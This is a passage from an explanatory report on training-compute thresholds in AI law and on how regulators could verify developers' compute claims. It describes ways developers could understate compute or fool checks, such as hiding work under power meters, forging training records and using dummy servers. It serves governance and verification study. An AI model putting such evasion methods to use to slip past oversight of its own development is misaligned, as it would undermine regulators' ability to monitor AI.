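Once the authority knows whom to contact, a letter may be enough. *Location Matters* (Dong, Satyadini and Sinning, 2025) describes an experiment with 12,000 small Indonesian businesses. The tax authority sent different letters to randomly chosen groups and no letter to another group. All the letters improved compliance, but those that warned of enforcement worked best and substantially raised the share of businesses that filed.

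Audits can also discourage people from filing at all. Guyton, Leibel and colleagues (2018), in *Tax Enforcement and Tax Policy*, found that Americans whose tax-credit claims the IRS had audited by mail were less likely to claim the credit in later years, and less likely to file a return. An authority that looks only at the returns it receives could mistake the absence of these people for better compliance.

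### The burden on honest factories

In the original example, 1,160 of the 1,400 reports in the band are true, and 160 of those come from factories that cut their emissions because of the charge. Auditing the band therefore burdens the factories that responded as the government hoped.

The cost of being audited may be too small to discourage real cuts. If an audit takes up $6,700 of a factory's time, as in the American estimate, a 20 percent chance of an audit each year costs the factory $1,340 a year on average, compared with the $50,000 charge it avoids by staying below the threshold. The audit cost would matter more at a threshold where the saving is only a few thousand dollars.

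The regulator can also begin with a cheaper check, such as asking for fuel invoices by mail, but it's less clear how such checks affect later reports. Beer, Erard and colleagues (2025) note that researchers have paid little attention to whether mail audits deter later cheating. The mail audits of tax-credit claims led some Americans to stop filing.

Another possibility is to compensate honest factories. According to Caltech, the economists Kim Border and Joel Sobel calculated that the most efficient tax system would pay a rebate to people whose audits showed they had told the truth. Border doubted that lawmakers would agree, and thought it might be unfair to honest people who weren't audited. Paying factories only for their time avoids most of that unfairness. With 140 audits in the band, about 116 honest factories would receive $6,700 each, about $777,000 in total, while the 24 dishonest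 ones would pay $6 million.

The regulator can use other records to rule out some audits. For example, if a factory's fuel deliveries fell by as much as its reported emissions, the regulator can take it off the audit list without a visit.

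## How developers count and report training compute

AI developers also face thresholds, which apply to *training compute*, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The usual unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, such as one addition or multiplication. Developers calculate the total themselves, either from the size of the model and its training data or from the number of chips and how long they ran.

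Lawmakers use training compute as a proxy for what a model can do. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) describe it as imperfect but fairly easy for developers to estimate, even before training starts.

### Compute thresholds in law

| Law | Threshold (operations) | Who has the main duties | Start date | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
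| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | Any company offering such a model in the EU | August 2025 (fines from August 2026) | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ | Developers with revenue over $500 million | January 2026 | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10²⁶ | Developers with revenue over $500 million | January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |

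The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model, such as the one behind a chatbot, poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ (ten trillion trillion) operations. The provider, meaning the company that offers the model, must then test it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from cyberattacks. A provider can argue that its model is an exception, and the European Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk if it is as capable as those above it.

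The EU amended the act in July 2026, but none of the 11 changes listed in *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide to the amendments, affects the compute threshold. The current text of *Article 51* on the European Commission's website still contains the figure of 10²⁵ and lets the Commission change it as technology develops. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that experts and EU governments had urged an update and that tens more models would probably pass the threshold within months. The Commission had not committed to changing the threshold, although its page on *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* describes it as under review.

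A provider has to notify the Commission within two weeks of passing the threshold or learning that it will. The Commission expects the provider to estimate total training compute before the main training run begins, and to keep track of the total afterward if the estimate is below 10²⁵ FLOP. In the notification, the provider gives the amount to two significant figures and explains how it made the estimate.

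A provider that expects to stay below the threshold doesn't send a notification, so the Commission's records, like the federal greenhouse gas data, don't cover models below it. Most of these providers must still keep technical documentation that the Commission can request, but those that release their models under a free and open-source license are generally exempt.

*Article 101*, on the European Commission's website, allows the Commission to fine a provider that breaks the rules or supplies incorrect, incomplete or misleading information, whether intentionally or negligently. A company with a turnover of €2 billion could owe up to €60 million. The Commission has been able to impose these fines only since August 2, 2026 (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

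California's SB 53 applies to general-purpose models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. Its main duties, including publishing a plan for managing catastrophic risks, apply to developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the year before (Skadden, *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model*, 2025). An owner therefore can't escape these duties by splitting the company in two, as some Spanish owners reportedly did to stay below €6 million in revenue.

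The law doesn't require developers to file a compute figure, and each developer decides for itself whether the law covers it. The ban on false statements applies to statements about catastrophic risks and how the developer manages them, not to the compute count. A large developer that wrongly decided it wasn't covered would mainly be at fault for failing to publish the required documents.

New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators on amendments that brought it close to California's law. It requires large developers to publish their safety protocols and report serious incidents within 72 hours. The state attorney general can sue developers that make false statements or fail to report.

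### Counting from the model or from the chips

The first method uses the size of the model and the amount of text. A model consists of *parameters*, numbers that training adjusts, and it reads text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, the model first makes a prediction (the forward pass), which takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters (the backward pass) takes about four more. The total is therefore

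training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens.

Training a 100-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10¹¹ × 1.5 × 10¹³ = 9 × 10²⁴ operations, 10 percent below the EU threshold.

The chips may perform more operations than that. Storing intermediate results from the forward pass until the backward pass needs them takes a lot of memory, so developers often discard them and repeat the forward pass later. If they repeat all of it, the chips perform eight operations per parameter and token instead of six, for a total of 1.2 × 10²⁵.

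The second method starts from the chips:

training compute = chips × seconds × peak speed × utilization.

Utilization is the share of their peak speed that the chips reach. Suppose the developer ran 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 28 days at an average utilization of 50 percent. Each chip has a peak speed of 989 trillion operations a second. The result is again about 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, because this method counts the repeated forward passes.

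The two methods put the training run on opposite sides of the threshold. The European Commission's guidelines allow developers to leave out repeated forward passes, so a developer that starts from chip hours can subtract them. This is the same as using a utilization of 37.5 percent, and it lowers the total to 9 × 10²⁴. The lower figure is correct under the guidelines, although the chips performed 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations.

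Both methods can also produce wrong totals by accident. Developers don't always measure utilization, and the Commission's examples assume it is 50 percent. If utilization was actually 40 percent, the calculated total is a quarter too high.

The formula based on model size works for models that use all their parameters on every token, but many recent models use only a fraction of them. A model with a trillion parameters that uses 50 billion per token needs about as much compute as an ordinary model with 50 billion, so entering the full trillion would overstate the total twentyfold. The formula also leaves out the computation that relates each token to the others in the same passage. This adds little when passages are short, but it can roughly double the operations per token for a model with 100 billion parameters and passages of about 130,000 tokens.

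### What belongs in the total

The EU threshold applies to cumulative compute. Providers should generally count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, including any further training they do after release. The table adds invented amounts to the example.

| Activity | Operations performed | Operations that count in the EU |
|---|---|---|
| Main training run | 9.0 × 10²⁴ | 9.0 × 10²⁴ |
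| Repeated forward passes | 3.0 × 10²⁴ | 0 |
| Writing 3 trillion tokens of private synthetic text, of which the developer used 1 trillion | 0.6 × 10²⁴ | 0.6 × 10²⁴ |
| Fine-tuning and other later training | 0.5 × 10²⁴ | 0.5 × 10²⁴ |
| Experiments that taught the staff better methods | 2.0 × 10²⁴ | 0 |
| Safety tests | 0.1 × 10²⁴ | 0 |
| **Total** | **15.2 × 10²⁴** | **10.1 × 10²⁴** |

The main run alone is below the threshold, but the compute for synthetic text (text written by a model) and later training puts this developer just over it. Generating synthetic text takes only forward passes, at two operations per parameter per token. The developer has to count the compute for text it discarded as well as text it used, but not for synthetic text that is publicly available.

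Providers can also leave out the compute that went into a "parent" model when they train a smaller model to imitate it, a technique called distillation. But if they build a new model from the parameters of existing models, they have to include the compute that went into those models.

Some of these totals are hard to track because, for example, a team may generate synthetic text before anyone has decided which model will train on it. The Commission therefore accepts any method of estimation as long as, in the provider's best judgment, the result is accurate to within 30 percent of the reported figure. A provider that estimates 9 × 10²⁴ could have used anything from 6.3 × 10²⁴ to 11.7 × 10²⁴. Any estimate between about 7.7 × 10²⁴ and the threshold of 10²⁵ could come from a careful provider whose model is actually over the threshold.

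California's count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) or other material modification, according to Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). The law has no list of exclusions like the Commission's. For a model with a trillion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens, the formula gives 9 × 10²⁵ operations, but the chips perform 1.2 × 10²⁶ if they repeat every forward pass. Read literally, the law might count the repeated operations, which would put the model over California's threshold of 10²⁶.

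### How a developer could stay below the threshold

Suppose a developer plans to train a model with 120 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens, which would take 1.08 × 10²⁵ operations. The developer would rather avoid the duties that begin at 10²⁵. It can respond in the same four ways as the factory manager.

| Response | Compute at release | Compute after later training | Developer's own figure at release | Lawful in the EU without notifying? |
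|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real: trains on 13 trillion tokens | 9.4 × 10²⁴ | 9.4 × 10²⁴ | 9.4 × 10²⁴ | Yes |
| Retiming: leaves the last 2 trillion tokens until after release | 9.4 × 10²⁴ | 1.08 × 10²⁵ | 9.4 × 10²⁴ | Only if it hadn't planned the later training |
| Favorable count: relies on the lower of two reasonable estimates | 1.08 × 10²⁵ | 1.08 × 10²⁵ | 9.4 × 10²⁴ | Arguable |
| Misreporting: trains on 15 trillion tokens and records 13 trillion | 1.08 × 10²⁵ | 1.08 × 10²⁵ | 9.4 × 10²⁴ | No |

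A developer can also reduce the compute it actually uses by finding a better training method. Unlike burning less fuel in a factory, this doesn't necessarily reduce the risk, because the model may be just as capable. The Commission could still designate such a model based on its capabilities.

Retiming training works less well for a developer than retiming does for a factory, whose count starts again every January, because a model's total training compute only grows. A developer that already plans further training also has to include it in the first estimate, so postponing that training doesn't postpone the notification.

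The AI Act gave developers one good reason to release a model earlier. Providers that put a model on the market before August 2, 2025, have until August 2, 2027, to comply, while later models had to comply from the start. A developer that brought a release forward by a few weeks could gain up to two extra years to comply, much as American investors saved tax by selling shares in December 1986.

The 30 percent margin gives developers much more room to choose a favorable count lawfully than the emissions methods do in the factory example. If two independent estimates are each equally likely to be 20 percent too high or 20 percent too low, always using the lower one makes the figure 10 percent too low on average, compared with 1.5 percent in the factory example.

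The guidelines are unclear on whether a developer may rely on the lower estimate when it has good reason to believe the higher one. A figure of 9.4 × 10²⁴ is within 30 percent of 1.08 × 10²⁵, so it arguably meets the accuracy standard. But the law's threshold applies to the compute the developer actually used. The guidelines also aren't binding, and the EU's Court of Justice has final authority to interpret the law.

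Dividing a model's training between companies can keep each of them below the threshold of 10²⁵ operations, even if the finished model exceeds it. Suppose one company trains a model with 9 × 10²⁴ operations, and an unrelated company later adds 2 × 10²⁴, for a total of 1.1 × 10²⁵. The Commission generally treats a company that modifies someone else's model as a provider only if it adds more than a third of the original compute, and the second company added less than that. The first company apparently doesn't have to count work that others did independently, so neither company would pass the threshold. If the second company was working on behalf of the first, the first has to count the second's share. The Commission's *General FAQ* defends the one-third rule as a way to avoid treating the vast majority of companies that adapt existing models as providers.

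In the EU, a developer that falsifies its training compute count to stay below the threshold usually wouldn't file a report. The false figure would exist only in its own records, unless the Commission asked for them.

### Why a figure below the threshold proves little

Developers have many ordinary reasons to train a model with slightly less than 10²⁵ operations. They may have run out of money, chips or good data, or they may want a small model that is cheap to run. A team might also choose 10²⁵ as a compute budget because it is a round number, without thinking of the law. An estimate made before the run can differ from the final total because the plan changed.

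A density test wouldn't help because it needs far more reports than the tens of models near this threshold could supply, and models below the threshold don't trigger a notification.

The largest developers have little to gain from lowering their reported training compute by 10 percent. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, writes that the compute behind the leading models has doubled about every six months. At that rate it grows tenfold in about 20 months, so the leading models soon far exceed a fixed threshold. The temptation to underreport is probably strongest for smaller companies whose models are only now reaching 10²⁵ FLOP.

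No regulator or researcher appears to have documented a developer misreporting its training compute to stay below a legal threshold. This is weak evidence of honesty, because hardly anyone has been in a position to detect misreporting. Ansari reviewed the rules in the EU, the United States and Britain and found that none of the three had set up an independent technical way to check the figures. By December 2026, the European Commission had been able to fine providers for only four months. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission had sent OpenAI and Anthropic questions about safety incidents, not compute. It also describes an open letter in which three advocacy groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers urged EU leaders to build the capacity to verify developers' compute claims.

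### A limit based on perplexity

On November 30, 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far their models may exceed human ability. A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested using *perplexity*, which measures how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen, as the yardstick.

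For each token in a passage, the model gives a probability to every token that might come next. Perplexity depends on the probabilities it gave to the tokens that really did come next:

perplexity = *e* raised to the power of −(average of ln *p*),

where *p* is the probability of each correct token. If the model gives every correct token a probability of one quarter, its perplexity is 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. A better model has a lower perplexity.

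A perplexity limit would account for better training methods, which a compute threshold does not. If a developer found a way to predict text equally well with half the compute, its model would be just as close to the perplexity limit as before.

Jared Kaplan of Anthropic objected four days later in the company's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Kaplan was the lead author of the 2020 paper that the Commission cites for its compute formula. He argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game, and that limits based on it would push companies toward more reinforcement learning. He also published Anthropic's figures on the measure and offered to collaborate.

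Developers could plausibly game a perplexity measure, because several choices affect the result. One is how a model divides text into tokens. Suppose one model has a perplexity of 4 on a passage that it divides into 1,000 tokens, and a second model gives the passage the same probability but divides it into 800 tokens. The second model's perplexity is 4 to the power of 1,000 ÷ 800, or about 5.7, so it looks worse although it predicts the passage equally well. Averaging over characters instead of tokens would fix this. Settling which text to use and at what stage of training to measure is harder.

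A developer would benefit from having a perplexity above a regulatory limit, so it would gain by making its model look worse at predicting text. It could do this without making the model less useful, because training a model to follow instructions or solve problems can raise its perplexity on ordinary text.

Reinforcement learning can make a model much better at tasks such as writing software without making it better at predicting text. A developer near a perplexity limit could therefore shift effort from text prediction to reinforcement learning and report an accurate perplexity for a much more capable model. The compute thresholds in the EU and California count both kinds of training.

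## Checking reported training compute

The developer in the earlier misreporting example trained its model on 15 trillion tokens but recorded only 13 trillion. It therefore reported 9.4 × 10²⁴ operations, which is 13 percent below the true 1.08 × 10²⁵ and just under the EU threshold of 10²⁵. A useful check has to be accurate enough to detect a gap of that size.

### Too few models for a density test

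Suppose 12 models have reported compute close to the threshold, 8 just below it and 4 just above. If each model was equally likely to land on either side, 8 or more would land below it about 19 percent of the time, and 9 or more about 7 percent of the time. With the same proportions among 1,200 models, the 800 below the threshold would be more than 11 standard deviations above the expected 600, and chance could not plausibly explain the difference.

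There may never be that many models. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, projects that tens to hundreds of models will have been trained with more than 10²⁶ operations by 2030, and only some of those will be close to that figure. Comparing developers who rent their chips with those who own them would also be limited by the small number of models.

Even a sharp break among 1,200 models wouldn't prove misreporting, because developers can control how much compute they actually use. They choose the number of parameters and tokens before training starts and can stop at an exact token, just as a French employer can stop hiring at 49 employees.

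The small numbers do have one advantage. A regulator with a few dozen models near a threshold can examine each of them instead of choosing a sample. It could use several methods:

| Method | What the checker needs | Does it exist yet? |
|---|---|---|
| Outside estimate | Published details, chip counts or test scores | Yes |
| Comparison with bills and logs | The developer's invoices and training records | Yes, given the legal power to request them |
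| Reports from cloud providers | Billing and usage records for each customer | The records exist, but a reporting system would be new |
| Compute accounting | Chip counts, a list of all workloads and probably sensors on site | Only in small experiments |
| Partial re-running | Saved copies of the model, the training data and the code | Only for small models |
| Signed hardware counts | A secure device in or beside each chip | No |

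### Estimates from outside

Epoch AI's *Estimation* explains how Epoch works out training compute for its public database. Epoch prefers to calculate the number of operations from the model's size and the amount of training data. This doesn't help against a developer that lies about its data, because the estimate would be based on a false figure, such as 13 trillion tokens.

The institute's other main method starts from the hardware. For example, OpenAI wrote that it trained an image model, iGPT-L, for roughly 2,500 days of work by a single V100 chip. The chip's peak speed is 125 trillion operations a second, and Epoch AI assumed a utilization of 30 percent:

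2,500 days × 86,400 seconds × 1.25 × 10¹⁴ × 0.3 = 8.1 × 10²¹ operations.

Large training runs typically reach 30 to 50 percent of their hardware's peak speed, so assuming 50 percent utilization instead of 30 percent raises the compute estimate by two thirds.

When a developer publishes almost nothing, Epoch AI can estimate compute from a model's scores on standard tests. It fits a curve relating scores to compute for models whose compute it knows, then finds the compute that matches the new model's scores. A developer with a better training method would seem to have used more compute than it did, so an honest report could look false.

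Epoch AI gives each estimate one of three error ranges, which should contain the true value 90 percent of the time.

| Confidence | Error range | Estimate needed before the whole range is above 10²⁵ |
|---|---|---|
| Confident | 3 times too high or too low | 3 × 10²⁵ |
| Likely | 10 times | 10²⁶ |
| Speculative | 31 times | 3.1 × 10²⁶ |

The developer in the example used 1.08 × 10²⁵ operations, so none of these ranges would expose it. Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4 is in the speculative group.

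Rough estimates would be more useful under a rule with two thresholds far apart. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to verify international AI agreements, lists the limits in eight proposals. Three of them would ban training above one threshold, such as 10²⁷ FLOP, and require licenses or monitoring from a threshold 100 times lower, such as 10²⁵ FLOP. A developer with a banned model would have to understate its compute at least a hundredfold to escape monitoring altogether, and even a speculative estimate would probably reveal that.

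Electricity use can help show how many chips a site is running. Epoch AI calculates a site's power by multiplying the chips' rated power by 1.82 to account for the rest of the server and by 1.08 for cooling and other overhead. For 10,000 H100 chips rated at 700 watts each, this gives about 13.8 megawatts. But the chips draw the same power whether they train on 13 trillion tokens or 15 trillion. At 37.5 percent utilization, the larger run takes 34 days instead of 29, so an outsider would need to know when the run started and ended to tell the two apart.

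### Bills, purchases and logs

A regulator with access to the developer's records can look for inconsistencies, as researchers did with Spanish companies' sales and materials. The full run took about 8.1 million chip-hours. If the developer's cloud bill lists all of them and its report claims only 9.4 × 10²⁴ operations, the two are consistent only if the chips ran at 32.5 percent of peak speed instead of 37.5 percent.

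Both figures are within the usual range, so the regulator can't detect the lie from the bill alone. The report becomes more suspicious if the developer's other runs on the same chips reached 37 or 38 percent. The regulator could then ask for the training log, which records how many tokens the model processed each minute. The developer could edit the log, but it would also have to change the dates on its saved copies of the model and any other record that shows the pace of training.

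Chip purchases are a much weaker check on a large developer. Ten thousand H100s can perform more than 10²⁶ operations in a year, enough to train ten models using 10²⁵ operations each. Purchases are better for showing that a small company did not reach a threshold. A company that had only 500 H100s for a year could not have reached 10²⁵ operations, even at 50 percent utilization, unless it also rented chips.

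### Reports from cloud providers

Many developers rent their chips, so a cloud provider could report their use to the regulator the way employers report wages. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) sets out a procedure for this. The provider would calculate each customer's compute from chip time, check the total against the hours it billed, and report it twice a year. If it couldn't measure utilization, it would apply a standard assumption or estimate utilization from power use.

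The proposal is meant to enforce possible US limits on how much computing foreign cloud companies may sell. As of July 2026, US export rules did not directly cover cloud access. The same reports could also support a threshold on training compute. Avellar and Grunewald rate the method as only moderately effective because a sophisticated customer could evade it, for example by dividing its work among several providers. They suggest that providers share information, as banks do to detect fraud.

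Ansari rates using billing records as feasible now, but notes that they don't cover computers a company owns. Some of the largest developers, including Google, have their own data centers.

A provider's total also includes work that doesn't count toward the threshold. In the earlier EU example, only about two thirds of the operations counted. The provider can't tell from the hours it billed which work counts.

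A compute provider has less incentive to report accurately than a Spanish business customer, who loses a tax refund if a purchase goes unrecorded. The provider wants to bill for every hour of compute, but it loses nothing by leaving some hours out of its report to the regulator, and it may want to please a large customer. The regulator should therefore compare the reports with invoices and payments.

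### Accounting for a whole data center

*Compute accounting* means checking that the work a developer declares adds up to what its data center did. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes several versions. In the simplest, the verifier counts the hours the chips were active and subtracts the hours each declared job should have taken. The verifier assumes every job ran efficiently, so the developer can't explain extra hours by claiming its software was slow.

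Suppose the developer's 10,000 chips are active for 90 days, or 21.6 million chip-hours. The declared training run accounts for 7.0 million chip-hours and other verified work for 12.9 million, which leaves 1.7 million, about 8 percent of the total, unexplained. A secret run of 10²⁵ operations would take about 7.5 million chip-hours, so the verifier can rule one out. The 2 trillion missing tokens took 1.1 million chip-hours, which would fit within the unexplained time.

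The gap is hard to close because efficient utilization is uncertain. According to Baker and colleagues, it ranges from below 1 percent to around 90 percent, depending on the type of work, the hardware and the software. A developer could also inflate its declared work, for instance by claiming it ran the same job twice.

#### Measuring power

A meter on the power supply could provide a figure that the developer doesn't control. But the energy a chip uses per operation varies widely, depending on the operation. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, measured 19.5 trillionths of a joule for the most energy-intensive operations on an Nvidia A100 and 0.8 for the least. A developer can run its declared work in a way that saves energy and use that energy for hidden work.

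When they tried this attack, some runs did all the declared work plus hidden work equal to up to 41 percent of the chip's capacity, while using the same energy as an honest run. The table gives their upper limits on the hidden work that a meter can't rule out, as a share of capacity.

| What the verifier has or assumes | Most hidden work the meter can't rule out |
|---|---|
| Power meter and confirmed number format of the declared work | 116% |
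| Also re-runs the declared work to measure its energy use | 34% |
| Also assumes that hidden work resembles ordinary AI work and that the chip never fully idles | 5.9% |

The first figure can exceed 100 percent because hidden work may use a number format that runs faster. The last two figures also require the verifier to know the chip's clock speed, and Kimpson and colleagues write that no method for determining it is ready to use. If the verifier doesn't know the clock speed, re-running the declared work hardly helps.

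Across the developer's 10,000 chips over 34 days, 5.9 percent of capacity would be about 1.7 × 10²⁴ operations, still more than the 1.44 × 10²⁴ the developer left out. The comparison is rough because the measurements come from single chips of an older type.

Power patterns may be better for identifying what kind of work a chip is doing. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clamped a sensor to the power supply of one Nvidia H200 and recorded its current while it was idle or answering prompts. Software then flagged any five-second stretch that didn't resemble those recordings. It caught at least 99.9 percent of the stretches that contained training, including training disguised in five ways, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

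At that rate, 10,000 chips would produce more than 1,000 false alarms an hour, although a rate based on one alarm is very uncertain. The developer could also spoil the original recordings used to set the alarm level. When Kimpson added 18 stretches of training to the original 340, the software missed one type of hidden training completely and gave no sign that anything was wrong. The experiment used a very small model, with 168 million parameters. Even a perfect version of the software would not catch the developer in the example, which admits to training and lies only about how much it did.

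#### Counting the chips

All these versions assume that the verifier knows how many chips there are. Avellar and Grunewald describe a 2026 US indictment of three men linked to the server maker Super Micro on charges of smuggling chips to China. Prosecutors say the scheme used dummy servers with copied serial-number stickers to fool inspectors after the real ones had been shipped out. A developer could do the same to hide a second data center, so inspectors need to test that the machines work.

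### Re-running part of the training

A verifier can test a developer's training record by repeating parts of the training. The developer saves copies of the model at regular intervals, along with the data used to train it between copies. The verifier picks a few intervals at random, retrains from the copy at the start of each one using the recorded data, and checks that the result matches the next copy.

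Suppose the record of 13 trillion tokens has 13,000 intervals of a billion tokens each. The chance of catching the developer depends on how it hid the other 2 trillion:

- **Spread out.** If 2,000 of the intervals really used 2 billion tokens each, re-running 20 intervals has a 96 percent chance of including at least one of them.
- **All in one place.** If a single interval hides all 2 trillion tokens, the chance is only 0.15 percent. The verifier would do better to start with the intervals in which the model changed most.

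20 intervals are only 0.15 percent of the recorded training. The size of the understatement matters less for this method than for the others, since the verifier is looking for a broken link instead of estimating a total.

The results won't match exactly even if the developer is honest, because chips introduce small random differences. Baker and colleagues report that in some experiments these differences were small compared with the signs of cheating.

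Forged records are a more serious problem. *SciCheck* (2026), which adapts re-running to scientific research, cites work showing that a cheater can forge a record that passes the check using less computation than honest training takes. A developer near a threshold wants to hide training, not claim training it never did as those cheaters do, but it could use the same method to forge a record of a shorter training run that ends in the same model.

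Recording training as it happens would make it harder to invent a false history afterward. Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, built software that signs a fingerprint of the model and its data at every update and replays random updates during the run. They designed it to show which data a model had seen, but the same record could be used to count tokens. It slowed training by up to 19 percent at 2 billion parameters, the largest size they tested. The practical version assumes that the developer can't tamper with a disguised program running on its own computers. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) instead proposes fingerprinting all the data that enters or leaves a group of AI chips, without needing a processor that both sides trust.

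### Signed counts from the hardware

Nvidia's H100 chips already have counters for the operations they perform. Ansari considers these too weak to use against a dishonest owner, because they were built for debugging and the owner can access them through the chip's firmware.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing each chip in an enclosure with a second processor that monitors everything going in and out. Opening the enclosure would erase the secret key that the processor uses to sign its reports. The processors on thousands of chips could combine their compute counts and sign a statement that a model used less than a set amount of compute, without revealing the exact figure.

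A count like this could be accurate enough to catch a 13 percent understatement, but it would have to follow the legal definition. An honestly reported run of 13 trillion tokens involves 1.25 × 10²⁵ operations if every forward pass is repeated, so in the EU the processor would have to identify the repeated passes and exclude them.

Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, wanted the devices to be ready for large-scale use by 2027. In April 2026, Ansari still classed on-chip counting as a research problem with no working prototypes. Petrie and Aarne estimate that once a manufacturer begins work, chips with a built-in version would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace older ones in leading AI development. Adding a device to existing chips would be faster, but it might be easier for the owner to disconnect.

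### What insiders know

The EU allows a 30 percent margin for estimates, so a regulator that proved the true training compute was 1.08 × 10²⁵ FLOP would still have to show that the developer hadn't made an allowable error. An engineer who worked on the run may know that the team deliberately recorded a false count of 13 trillion tokens, but no meter can detect that intent.

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expect whistleblower programs and interviews to be effective and note that both have strong precedents. Baker and colleagues are less sure, because their effectiveness depends on how many people are involved and how loyal those people are. Hiding a data center takes many people, but two or three might be able to change a token count. Interviewers could separately ask the engineers who prepared the data and those who ran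 the chips how long training lasted.

### Secrecy and cost

Developers can object that these checks would expose valuable secrets. This objection is strongest against re-running, which requires giving the verifier the model, data and code. Baker and colleagues suggest doing the work on a small group of computers that both sides guard, and releasing only a result such as "pass" or "fail". Some chips can also run an agreed program on encrypted data without showing the data to either side. The UK AI Security Institute has used this feature in a pilot with Anthropic, but to test a model's safety rather than check its compute.

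Such features are not fully secure. Intel counted 55 weaknesses in 2024 across its own and AMD's versions of these features and related security technology. Scher and Thiergart argue that physical inspections can often substitute for technology that isn't ready, but inspections are more intrusive. Invoices and records of training speed reveal much less than the model itself would, so a regulator could start with those and ask for a re-run only if the figures are inconsistent.

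The cost of checking depends mainly on whether the method needs new hardware. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) estimates how much computation it would take to re-run random samples of a model's answers to users, which would help show that a developer hadn't labeled training as customer service. For a service handling requests on the scale of OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, the estimate is 0.001 to 0.16 percent of the daily computation.

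Petrie and Aarne suggest that developers might tolerate sealed devices that add 1 or 2 percent to the cost of a data center, or 5 percent if regulations require them. Replacing existing chips would cost far more. Baker and colleagues estimate that 4 million H100s, at $30,000 each, would cost $120 billion.
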